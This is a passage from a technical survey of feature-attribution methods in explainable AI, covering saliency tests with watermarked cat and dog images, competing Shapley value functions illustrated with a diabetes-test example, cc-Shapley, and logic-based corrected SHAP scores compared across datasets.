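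They used 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs and prepared three versions of the training data. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the balanced version, half of each had one, and the third version had no watermarks. They trained 25 neural networks on each version, one for each combination of five data splits and five random starting points.

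The networks trained on confounded data relied on the watermark. Their AUROC, here the probability of ranking a random dog picture above a random cat picture, was 0.92 on confounded test images and 0.79 on balanced ones. For networks trained on balanced data, it was 0.89 on both. A score that measures reliance on the watermark should therefore differ substantially between the two groups of networks.

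Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods to every test image with and without the watermark. They divided the average importance of a pixel in the watermark area by the average for the whole image. This ratio was around 1 without the watermark and around 2 with it, for all three kinds of training data. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the training data were confounded or balanced explained only 2% to 3%.

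They attribute this to salience: the methods respond to bright or high-contrast parts of an image largely regardless of the model. The watermark's relative importance was highest for the networks trained without watermarks. The objection about model use has some force here, since the AUROC of these networks fell from 0.90 on clean images to 0.85 on confounded ones. The watermark evidently affected their outputs, and a nonzero score may correctly describe that effect. The near-identical scores for the confounded and balanced networks are much harder to defend, because those networks differed so much in how they used the watermark.

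Clark and colleagues also inverted the colour encoding, so that larger numbers stood for darker pixels, and trained the networks again. The pictures were unchanged, and the networks classified them about as well as before. But for Gradient SHAP (a gradient-based relative of Shapley values) and one variant of LRP, adding the watermark now lowered the relative importance of the area instead of raising it. Integrated Gradients showed the same reversal for the confounded and balanced networks. A likely cause is that Integrated Gradients multiplies by a pixel's distance from the baseline. With a baseline of zero, a bright pixel gets a large multiplier under the usual encoding and a small one under the inverted encoding, whatever the network has learned about cats and dogs.

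## A diabetes test scored with different Shapley values

*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) examines Shapley values using the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. Diabetes and the carbohydrates in the breakfast both raise blood glucose, so a good classifier needs both the glucose reading and the carbohydrate intake. Intake is a suppressor variable because it improves the prediction even though it has no statistical connection with diabetes here.

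Suppose a patient's reading is 130 and they ate 100 grams of carbohydrate. For the same optimal classifier, intake scores −0.23, −0.19, −0.09 or 0, depending on the variant of the Shapley value. The variants differ mainly in their value function $v$.

### What the axioms settle

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only one way of dividing credit satisfies four axioms:

- The scores add up to the difference between $v$ with all features known and $v$ with none known.
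- Two features that make the same difference to every group of other features get the same score.
- A feature that never changes $v$ gets zero.
- If one value function is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

Sarpong and Commey sketch the proof, which is short when there are only two features. Any $v$ is then a constant plus a combination of three simple games. The first pays out when feature 1 is known, the second when feature 2 is known, and the third only when both are. In the first two games, one feature never changes the payoff, so the other gets all the credit. In the third, the features are interchangeable and must share equally. If the games pay $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_{12}$, adding up the credit gives

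$$\phi_1 = c_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}c_{12}, \qquad \phi_2 = c_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}c_{12}$$

This argument doesn't mention the model $f$. Somebody has to turn $f$ into a value function $v$ first, and the axioms don't restrict how. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) list many ways researchers have done this and conclude that the variety makes the uniqueness result meaningless. That is a little strong, since the theorem still rules out every other division once $v$ is fixed. But the theorem can't be a reason to prefer one $v$ to another.

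### Four ways to leave a feature out

The four main value functions correspond to different questions about the diabetes test. Below, $x_S$ stands for the known values and $\bar S$ for the unknown features.

| Value function | $v(S)$ | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Single baseline | $f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$ | What is the output if the unknown entries come from one chosen comparison patient? |
| Marginal | $E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$ | What is the average output if the unknown entries come from randomly chosen patients? |
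| Conditional | $E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$ | What is the average output among patients who have the known values? |
| Causal | $E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$ | What would the average output be if someone gave patients the known values and their other features responded? |

The $do$ notation, due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, marks an intervention, which sets a variable from outside. (Another family of value functions, based on logic, records whether the known features guarantee the prediction.)

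A marginal score is the average of the single-baseline scores over baselines drawn from the data. One variant draws each unknown entry from a different patient, which also breaks the correlations among the unknown features. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate the effect with the function $x_1x_2$, where the two features are always equal and are 0 or 1 equally often. The average output is 0.5 if both entries come from the same patient and 0.25 if they come from different patients. The scores for the input (1, 1) therefore add up to 0.5 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. In the study *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated the variant with separate draws as the clearest, although it creates even more combinations of values that never occur.

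When the features are independent, the marginal and conditional value functions agree. The arguments are about correlated features.

### A feature that the model never reads

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a minimal example. The model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, so it ignores the second feature. In the data, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. The input to explain is (1, 1).

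The average output is 1/2 and the output for this input is 1, so the marginal scores and the conditional scores must each add up to 1/2. The two value functions differ only when $X_2$ alone is known. The marginal one takes the entry for $x_1$ from a random record, so the average output stays at 1/2. The conditional one averages over only the records with $X_2 = 1$, which all have $X_1 = 1$, so the average output is 1.

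| Value function | $v(\emptyset)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $v(\{1,2\})$ | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Causal, if $X_1$ causes $X_2$ | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Causal, if $X_2$ causes $X_1$ | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

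With the conditional value function, whichever feature comes first raises the expected output by 1/2 and the other adds nothing, so the two share the credit. The causal scores depend on which feature produces the other. If a third variable produces both, the scores are again 1/2 and 0. The recorded data would be the same in all these cases, so nobody could use it to choose between the last two rows.

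### The case for marginal scores

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in 2017 and defined it with the conditional value function. Because conditional averages are hard to estimate, they approximated them with marginal averages. Janzing and colleagues argue that SHAP should have been defined with marginal averages in the first place, and that attempts to improve the approximation were therefore misguided.

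Like Haufe and colleagues, they distinguish changes in the world from changes in the model's entries. The entries are the only causes of the output, and changing one leaves the others as they were. The others should therefore keep their usual joint distribution, which gives the marginal value function. On this view a marginal score is causal, but it describes interventions on entries, not on people. This argument seems correct for questions about the function $f$. A developer would be wrong to read the conditional score of 1/4 as a sign that the model responds to $x_2$.

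Their simulations are less informative. They use linear functions and define the true contribution of feature $j$ as $\alpha_j(x_j - E[X_j])$, where $\alpha_j$ is the feature's coefficient. For a linear function, this is exactly the marginal Shapley value, so the marginal scores could differ from the "truth" only through estimation error, while the conditional scores had to differ whenever correlations between features affected them.

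Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem with features the model ignores in real data. They trained a sparse linear model to predict disease progression from the records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used three of the ten available features, but the conditional method gave nonzero scores to the other seven. This is consistent with Shapley's third axiom, which requires a zero score only for features that never change $v$. A feature that $f$ ignores can still change $v$ when $v$ is a conditional average.

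They also point out that conditional scores can depend heavily on the estimation method. Suppose the software averages over training records that match the known values exactly, and every patient's value for every feature is unique. Any single feature then identifies the patient, so whichever feature comes first gets all the credit, and all features end up with equal scores. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would therefore give all ten features equal scores. Averaging over similar patients instead avoids this, but the scores then depend on how similar the patients have to be.

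Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a single baseline. They prove that only one scoring method that uses such a baseline satisfies a set of conditions stated in terms of $f$ itself. One condition is that when $f$ never decreases in a feature, raising that feature's value must not lower its score. Replacing this condition with a proportionality rule singles out Integrated Gradients instead, which divides some outputs differently. So this theorem does not settle which method to use either, and the user still has to pick a baseline.

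The critics of conditional scores also disagree about whether to compare an input with the feature averages. For $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2$ with independent features, an input of (2, 2) and averages of 1.2 and 1.6, the scores are 0.8 and 0.4. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry, because the function treats the two features alike and their values are equal. Janzing and colleagues reply that the value further from its average contributes more to the unusual output. Their reply is convincing if the question is why the output differs from the average output.

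### The case against them

Marginal scores require the model's outputs for impossible inputs. In the minimal example, the calculation evaluates $f$ at (1, 0) and (0, 1), although the two features are always equal. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a dataset whose third feature is the product of the first two. Replacing only the third feature almost always produces a record in which it no longer equals that product, and the model has learned little about such records.

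The effect on the scores can be arbitrarily large. Suppose a second model computes $x_1 + 5(x_1 - x_2)$. It gives the same output as the first for every record that can occur, because the term in brackets is then zero. But for the input (1, 1), the marginal scores are 3 and −2.5 instead of 1/2 and 0, while the conditional scores are still 1/4 and 1/4. The marginal scores correctly describe the second function, but their size comes from its behaviour on inputs that cannot appear in training or test data. Kumar and colleagues cite work showing that a dishonest developer can exploit this by building a model that discriminates on real inputs but behaves differently on the artificial ones that KernelSHAP creates, so that the explanation looks fair.

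Kumar and colleagues call the choice a "catch-22" because the conditional value function has its own problems. It requires a model of how all the features are related, which can be harder to build than the original model. The scores also depend on which features the analyst lists, so two auditors of the same model could report different scores just because they listed different features. As in the example from Catav and colleagues, adding an exact copy of one feature can raise the scores of the others, even though the model's outputs stay the same.

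### True to the model or true to the data

Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are unsuitable as a general solution to feature importance. Chen, Janizek and colleagues, including Lundberg and Lee, reply in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that both versions are meaningful in the right application. They recommend marginal scores for learning about a particular model and conditional scores for learning about the world through a model.

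Their first experiment used loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, and a logistic regression that predicted default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them to their averages, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was nearly inevitable, because in a linear model a feature's marginal score is the change in log odds from setting that feature to its average. The result confirms what the score measures, but few applicants could make such changes.

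In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate each patient's response to a drug as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to keep a few features from each correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal scores did, because they also give credit to genes that the model dropped. Marginal scores did about as well when the team switched to Elastic Net, a type of regression that spreads weight over correlated features. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while calculating the conditional scores took six hours.

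Giving credit to features the model does not use can also help someone who suspects a hidden proxy. Chen and colleagues predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 people from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index (BMI) was not an input, so its marginal score was zero, but it still had a nonzero conditional score. A sensitive feature that developers had left out could also receive a nonzero conditional score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that checking the correlations would reveal such a proxy too.

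The distinction between the two purposes is sound and resolves much of the dispute, but it has not produced a common convention. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) describes the marginal version as dominant, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for tree-based models, default to the marginal version, and the shapr package offers the conditional version. A report that gives "SHAP values" without naming the value function therefore omits information its readers need.

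### Why a large breakfast seems to protect against diabetes

"True to the data" is also a misleading name. In the diabetes test, a conditional score can be nonzero for a feature that has no association with the disease. Martin and Haufe generate the glucose reading $G$ as

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

Here $C$ is carbohydrate intake in grams, with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25. $Y$ is 1 for the 15% of patients with diabetes and 0 for the rest, and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. $C$, $Y$ and $U$ are independent. The value function is $v(S) = E[Y \mid X_S]$, the probability of diabetes given the known features. It is defined using the disease rather than a classifier's output, but it equals the conditional value function for the optimal classifier.

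Three patients each have a reading of 130, which is 45 above the constant of 85. The first ate 20 grams of carbohydrate at breakfast, which accounts for 8 of the 45. The remaining 37 is close to the 40 that diabetes adds, and the probability of diabetes is about 99%. The second ate 60 grams, which accounts for 24, and the probability is 21%. The third ate 100 grams, which accounts for 40, and the probability is below 0.1%. Given the reading alone, the probability is 18%.

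The Shapley value of carbohydrate averages two differences:

$$\phi(C) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(Y{=}1 \mid C) - P(Y{=}1)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(Y{=}1 \mid C, G) - P(Y{=}1 \mid G)\big]$$

The first is zero, because intake alone carries no information about diabetes. After 100 grams, the second is about 0 − 0.18, so the score is −0.09. The score is +0.02 after 60 grams and +0.41 after 20 grams. Martin and Haufe use "negative relevance" to mean that the score falls as intake rises. Someone who plotted the scores could easily conclude that a large breakfast makes diabetes less likely.

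The cause is collider bias. A collider is a variable that two others both affect. Glucose is a collider here, because intake and diabetes both affect it. Two independent causes become associated among cases with the same value of their common effect. Intake and diabetes are not associated among patients in general, but among patients with a glucose reading of 130, those who ate little are more likely to be diabetic, since something else must have raised their glucose.

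The negative score is calculated correctly and could be useful. A doctor who has seen a reading of 130 should worry less after learning that the patient ate a large breakfast. In this example, asking about breakfast raises the share of correct diagnoses from about 95% to 98.5%. But it would be a mistake to treat the score as information about breakfast and diabetes in general, or as dietary advice.

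### Setting the glucose level instead of observing it

Martin and Haufe's causal context Shapley value, or cc-Shapley, keeps the usual weights but changes the differences that they average. To score feature $X_j$ in the context of other features $S$, it uses

$$E[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - E[Y \mid do(S)]$$

The feature being scored is observed, while an intervention sets the context. If doctors held every patient's glucose at 130 with an infusion, the reading would carry no information about diabetes or breakfast, and the probability of diabetes would be 15% whatever the patient had eaten. Both differences for carbohydrate are therefore zero, and so is its score.

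When glucose is being scored, carbohydrate intake is the context. Nothing else in the graph affects intake, so setting intake has the same consequences as observing it, and the glucose score is unchanged. For a reading of 130, the score is 0.44 after 20 grams, 0.04 after 60 grams and −0.06 after 100 grams. The doctor still uses the information about breakfast, but to interpret the glucose reading.

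The cc-Shapley method provably gives zero to any feature that has no open path to the target in the causal graph. An open path is a chain of arrows that could produce an association. If every open path in the graph does produce one, the method has the statistical association property.

Scoring each feature alone would also give carbohydrate a zero, but it would miss features that are informative only together, as in the product example $Y = X_1X_2$. Martin and Haufe use this example with values of 0 and 1, but each feature is then informative by itself, since learning that $X_1 = 1$ raises the expected product from 1/4 to 1/2. The example works with values of −1 and 1. For the input (1, 1), cc-Shapley then gives each feature 1/2, because both have arrows to the target. So the method can credit features that are informative only together and still give a suppressor variable zero.

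### Other Shapley values that use causes

Several other methods combine Shapley values with causal knowledge, and they give different scores in the breakfast example. The table lists their scores for a reading of 130, with the marginal and conditional scores of the optimal classifier for comparison.

| Method | Carbohydrate, 20 g | Carbohydrate, 60 g | Carbohydrate, 100 g | Glucose, after 20 g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
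| Marginal | 0.43 | −0.08 | −0.23 | 0.42 |
| Conditional | 0.41 | 0.02 | −0.09 | 0.44 |
| Causal Shapley values | 0.31 | −0.09 | −0.19 | 0.54 |
| do-Shapley | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.84 |
| cc-Shapley | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes et al., 2020) introduced the causal value function defined earlier. It concerns the classifier's output, which both features affect. Setting glucose to 130 while leaving the breakfasts as they are gives an average output of 0.38. Setting intake to 100 grams as well brings the output close to zero, but doesn't change whether anyone has diabetes. The negative score therefore describes the output correctly but is misleading about the disease.

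With do-Shapley, the intervention sets every feature, including the one being scored, and the outcome is the disease itself. Both features score zero, because neither breakfast nor glucose causes diabetes in this example. These scores are useful to someone looking for a way to prevent the disease, but they hide that glucose helps diagnose it.

Asymmetric Shapley values use conditional averages but consider only the orders in which causes come before their effects. Carbohydrate therefore always comes first and gets no credit, and glucose gets all of it. Martin and Haufe object that this method treats similar chains differently. If $X$ affects $M$ and $M$ affects the target, $X$ gets credit. If the target affects $M$ and $M$ affects $X$, then $M$ always comes first and $X$ gets no credit, even though $X$ alone would help predict the target.

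### Further experiments and the need for a causal graph

Martin and Haufe also constructed an example in which diabetes does depend on another feature, BMI. The probability of diabetes is 12% at a BMI of 25 and 27% at 35. Diabetes raises two blood sugar measurements, and a high BMI also raises them directly. The conditional Shapley value of BMI mostly falls as BMI rises, because among patients with the same measurements, a high BMI is an alternative explanation for high blood sugar. The cc-Shapley value rises with BMI and, in this graph, equals the score BMI would get on its own.

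A broader test used 3,000 random linear systems, each with eight features and a target. It compared one feature's regression coefficient before and after adding a second feature, which was either observed or set by intervention. When the second feature was mainly a collider, observing it often moved the coefficient far, while setting it left the coefficient almost unchanged. Because the systems were random, this suggests that the bias doesn't depend on carefully chosen examples.

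The evidence from real data is weaker. Martin and Haufe used measurements of eight proteins, with a causal graph from earlier research, and predicted the level of one protein from the others. One of these others, PKC, had a slight positive relationship with the target when considered alone. Its conditional Shapley values were mixed or negative, while cc-Shapley preserved the positive relationship. But nobody knows the correct scores for this data, and agreement with a one-feature analysis supports cc-Shapley only to a limited extent, since Martin and Haufe themselves consider such an analysis insufficient.

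The method also lacks completeness. For the patient who ate 20 grams, the probability of diabetes is 0.84 above the average of 0.15, but the two cc-Shapley scores add up to only 0.44. Martin and Haufe accept this because treating the scored feature and its context differently removes the bias. The method also takes a lot of computation. With eight features, each has 128 possible contexts, and a direct calculation fits two models for each one. Like PatternLocal, the method is unsuited to ordinary photographs, where a pixel has no fixed meaning.

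The biggest drawback is that someone must know the causal graph, and Martin and Haufe also assume that it omits no common causes. In the random linear systems, an algorithm recovered the graph from the data, but it relied on linear relations and non-Gaussian noise. *Causal SHAP* (2025), another variant, also estimates its graph from data. In general, different graphs can fit the same observations, as in the example where $X_1$ always equals $X_2$, so choosing between them takes experiments or expert knowledge.

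## A small decision tree whose deciding input scores zero

The arguments over the diabetes test were about correlated features, but a Shapley score can also mislead when features are independent. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, show this with a regression tree, which checks features one after another and returns a number. The tree has two features, each either 0 or 1. If $x_1 = 1$, the output is 1. If $x_1 = 0$, the output is −1/2 when $x_2 = 0$ and 3/2 when $x_2 = 1$.

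For the input (1, 1), the tree returns 1 without checking $x_2$. Yet the Shapley score is 0 for $x_1$ and 0.25 for $x_2$.

### How the zero comes about

Létoffé and colleagues treat all four inputs as equally likely, so the marginal and conditional value functions both average the output over the inputs that match (1, 1) on the known features.

| Known features | Matching inputs | Outputs | Average |
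|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) | −1/2, 3/2, 1, 1 | 3/4 |
| $x_1$ | (1, 0), (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | (0, 1), (1, 1) | 3/2, 1 | 5/4 |
| Both | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Averaging the difference each feature makes over the two possible orders gives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{4}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \tfrac{5}{4}\right) = \tfrac{1}{8} - \tfrac{1}{8} = 0$$

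$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{5}{4} - \tfrac{3}{4}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - 1\right) = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

So $x_1$ makes a difference in both orders, but the differences cancel. The scores also cancel across single baselines. $x_1$ scores +1/2 against (0, 0) and −1/2 against (0, 1). It scores 0 against the other two baselines, which already have $x_1 = 1$, so the average is again 0.

### Sets of features that guarantee the output

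Létoffé and colleagues judge the scores against a definition from logic. Let $v$ be the input to explain. A set of features $S$ is sufficient if every input that agrees with $v$ on $S$ gets the same output:

$$\forall x:\; x_S = v_S \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = f(v)$$

A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one feature makes it insufficient. Researchers call a minimal sufficient set an abductive explanation. In the tree, $\{x_1\}$ is the only one. The set $\{x_2\}$ is not sufficient because the tree outputs 3/2 at (0, 1).

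A contrastive set is instead a set of features that can change the output when only those features are free to vary. The only minimal contrastive set for (1, 1) is again $\{x_1\}$, since changing $x_1$ to 0 gives 3/2 and changing $x_2$ alone leaves the output the same.

The two kinds of set usually differ. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) gives the example of a program that rejects "accc". The only four-letter words it accepts are "bccc", "bcda", "abcd" and words that start with "ab", have any letter from c to z in third place and end in "e". Among four-letter words, the first and second letters guarantee the rejection, because no accepted word starts with "ac". The first and fourth also guarantee it, because no accepted word starts with "a" and ends with "c". The minimal sufficient sets of positions are therefore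 {1, 2} and {1, 4}. The minimal contrastive sets are {1}, because changing the first letter can give "bccc", and {2, 4}, because changing the second and fourth can give "abcd".

Each minimal sufficient set shares at least one feature with every contrastive set. If two such sets shared none, changing the features in the contrastive set could alter the output while the supposedly sufficient features stayed fixed. This relationship is called minimal hitting set duality, and programs use it to find all the sets of one kind from those of the other.

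A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. Contrastive sets give the same relevant features because of the duality. In "accc", every letter except the third is relevant. The definition comes from work on logical abduction in the 1990s. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) points out that counting only the sufficient sets with the fewest members would never make an irrelevant feature relevant.

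### Scores built on guarantees

Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula and replace the value function. Their version is 1 if a set is sufficient and 0 otherwise. In the tree, the value is 0 for no features, 1 for $\{x_1\}$, 0 for $\{x_2\}$ and 1 for both, so

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) = 1, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = 0$$

They call these corrected SHAP scores. The scores resemble a measure of voting power that Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed in 1954, which credits a voter for turning losing coalitions into winning ones. A feature's corrected score is the probability that the prediction first becomes guaranteed when that feature is fixed, if the features are fixed one by one in random order.

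The same team, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, prove in *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) that a corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. Suppose adding a feature makes a set sufficient. The enlarged set contains a minimal sufficient set, which must include the new feature, because otherwise the original set would already have been sufficient. An irrelevant feature belongs to no minimal sufficient set, so adding it never makes a difference. A relevant feature makes a difference at least once, when it joins the rest of its minimal sufficient set, and no difference is ever negative, so its score is positive.

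Formal feature attribution, which *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (2023) introduced, uses no game theory in its definition. The score of feature $i$ is the share of minimal sufficient sets that contain it:

$$\mathrm{FFA}(i) = \frac{|\{X \in \mathbb{A} : i \in X\}|}{|\mathbb{A}|}$$

where $\mathbb{A}$ is the collection of all minimal sufficient sets. In the tree, it also gives 1 and 0. A weighted variant lets each set divide one unit of credit among its members. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) shows that both versions match known indices of voting power. The scores for "accc" are:

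| Letter | Formal feature attribution | Weighted version | Corrected Shapley score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Second | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/6 |

Each number has an exact meaning. For example, a formal feature attribution of 1/2 for the second letter means that half of the minimal sufficient sets include it. But the first letter's score is twice the second's in two of the columns and four times the second's in the other.

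Logic determines which features are relevant but not how to rank them, so the ranking can change from one score to another. Suppose a model returns 1 if $x_1 = 1$, or if $x_2$, $x_3$ and at least one of $x_4$ and $x_5$ are 1. When all five features are 1, the minimal sufficient sets are $\{x_1\}$, $\{x_2, x_3, x_4\}$ and $\{x_2, x_3, x_5\}$. Formal feature attribution ranks $x_2$ above $x_1$, with scores of 2/3 and 1/3, while the corrected Shapley scores rank $x_1$ above $x_2$, at 0.70 and 0.12.

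### Larger and smoother examples

Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang argued against Shapley scores in a 2024 article, *Explainability is Not a Game*. They imagine a college that uses a decision tree to predict how many extracurricular activities each student will take up, and they give two versions of the tree. Both versions predict 1 for honours students and 0 for other students who don't study arts. For arts students who aren't honours students, the first version predicts 4 if they come from a non-urban household and 7 if they come from an urban one. The second version predicts 2 and 3, respectively.

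The table gives the Shapley scores for an urban honours student in the sciences.

| Feature | Arts predictions 4 and 7 | Arts predictions 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Honours | 0 | 0.28 |
| Urban household | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Field of study | −0.50 | −0.22 |

Honours status guarantees the prediction in both versions, yet it drops from first place to last because of students who have neither this student's status nor her field. The average prediction over all combinations of features explains the drop, although Marques-Silva and Huang call the reason "inscrutable". That average is 1.42 in the first version and 0.92 in the second, and the scores explain why a prediction of 1 is below average in the first and above average in the second. This comparison doesn't help a student who wants to know what determined her prediction.

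They also examined all 65,534 non-constant functions of four features in which every feature and the output are 0 or 1. In more than 99% of the functions, an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score for at least one input. This is less serious than it sounds, because an irrelevant feature can reasonably get a nonzero score. Suppose an alarm sounds if there is smoke or heat, and there is smoke but no heat. Smoke guarantees the alarm, so heat is irrelevant. The Shapley scores are 3/8 for smoke and −1/8 for the absence of heat. The negative score is reasonable because the absence of heat makes an alarm less likely when we don't know about the smoke. More serious errors are rarer. An irrelevant feature has the largest score in only 1.9% of the functions, and none of the functions reverses every score as the regression tree does.

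One could object that a tree with hand-picked outputs is artificial. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, reply with models whose features and outputs are real numbers. In one family of examples, both features are uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, and one member of the family can be written as

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 1 + (x_1 - 1)\,k(x_1, x_2)$$

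$$k = \begin{cases} 1 & x_1 \le 1,\; x_2 \le 1 \\ 7x_2 - 6 & x_1 \le 1,\; x_2 \ge 1 \\ 2 & x_1 \ge 1,\; x_2 \le 1 \\ 3 - x_2 & x_1 \ge 1,\; x_2 \ge 1 \end{cases}$$

If $x_1 = 1$, the second term vanishes and the output is 1 whatever $x_2$ is. For the input (1, 1), the four averages are again 3/4, 1, 5/4 and 1, so the scores are still 0 and 0.25. The function is Lipschitz continuous, meaning its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Létoffé and colleagues also argue that polynomials can smooth its corners without changing the averages, so requiring a differentiable model would not remove the problem.

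These examples prove that the reversal can happen without jumps in the output, but they don't show how often it happens in trained models. The continuous case also exposes a weakness in the idea of relevance, since $x_2$ counts as irrelevant but can matter if $x_1$ is measured slightly wrong. If $x_1$ is 0.95 instead of 1, raising $x_2$ from 1 to 2 lowers the output from 0.95 to 0.60.

### A comparison on eleven datasets

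In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) compared nuSHAP, a program they wrote to estimate the corrected scores, with the widely used SHAP program. They explained 520 predictions in all, 50 for each of ten tabular datasets and 20 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

Their measure, rank-biased overlap, compares the top five features in two rankings. It takes the share of features the rankings have in common in the top one, the top two and so on, and gives each share half the weight of the one before. The last column below shows the average overlap for two random rankings under this formula.

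| Dataset | Features | Model | Mean overlap | Random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iris | 4 | Decision tree | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| mux6 | 6 | Decision tree | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| corral | 6 | Logistic regression | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| spambase | 57 | Nearest neighbours | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| adult | 14 | Logistic regression | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| connect_4 | 42 | Nearest neighbours | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| spectf | 44 | Nearest neighbours | 0.20 | 0.04 |
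| dna | 180 | Boosted trees | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| clean1 | 166 | Boosted trees | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| coil2000 | 85 | Boosted trees | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| MNIST | 784 | Neural network | 0.00 | 0.00 |

These figures come from ranking SHAP scores by signed value. Ranking by absolute value changes most results only slightly, but raises the overlap for dna to 0.43.

In their 2026 overview, Létoffé and colleagues conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two programs. That fits MNIST and coil2000 but is too strong for iris and mux6, and on every dataset except MNIST the overlap is higher than for random rankings. Even identical rankings could not have an overlap of 1, because the weights of the five steps add up to only 0.97, or 0.94 for the four features of iris. The 2025 paper nevertheless describes the absence of a 1 as surprising. The highest overlaps recorded are exactly 0.97 for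 mux6 and 0.94 for iris, so the two programs probably agreed completely on some inputs.

It is also unclear which program accounts for the low overlap. For speed, nuSHAP tests whether a set of features is sufficient only on the inputs that SHAP sampled. For corral and mux6, the samples covered nearly all of the 64 possible inputs, so the test was almost exact. For MNIST, SHAP sampled about 2,900 images of 784 pixels each. A few pixel values may be enough to rule out every sampled image that the network classified differently, but that does not guarantee the prediction for other images. The claim that nuSHAP cannot mislead therefore holds only for the sampled inputs.

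A low overlap shows only that the scores differ. *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (2020) compared the top four features under SHAP and two other scores, and also found limited overlap. It attributed this to differences between the methods and the probability distributions behind them, and did not treat any one score as the standard for the others.

### What the zero was supposed to mean

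The best defence of the original score is that it correctly divides the 1/4 by which the tree's output exceeds its average, as Shapley's axioms require, and was never a measure of sufficiency. *ASTERYX* (Boumazouza, Cheikh-Alili et al., 2021) had already separated the two tasks, using sufficient sets to explain why a model made a prediction and numerical scores to measure how far each feature influenced it.

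This defence justifies the score of zero but not the usual reading of it. Both critics and supporters cite a 2010 paper by Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko for the rule that a score of 0 indicates no contribution. That rule is wrong for this tree even when contribution is measured the way the score measures it, since $x_1$ moves the expected output by 1/4 in one order and by −1/4 in the other. Someone who dropped $x_1$ because it scored zero would be left with a model that can't determine whether the output at this input is 1 or 3/2.

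Zezhen He and Yaron Shaposhnik, whom Létoffé and colleagues quote, also defend SHAP. They acknowledge the criticism but point to SHAP's "demonstrated effectiveness", its role in scientific discoveries and more than 34,000 citations of the paper that introduced it. Létoffé and colleagues answer that popularity does not establish rigour, and they want the most significant conclusions drawn with SHAP to be reassessed. They are right about popularity, but anyone arguing for reassessing a particular study would also have to show that its conclusions relied on reading the scores as statements about sufficiency.

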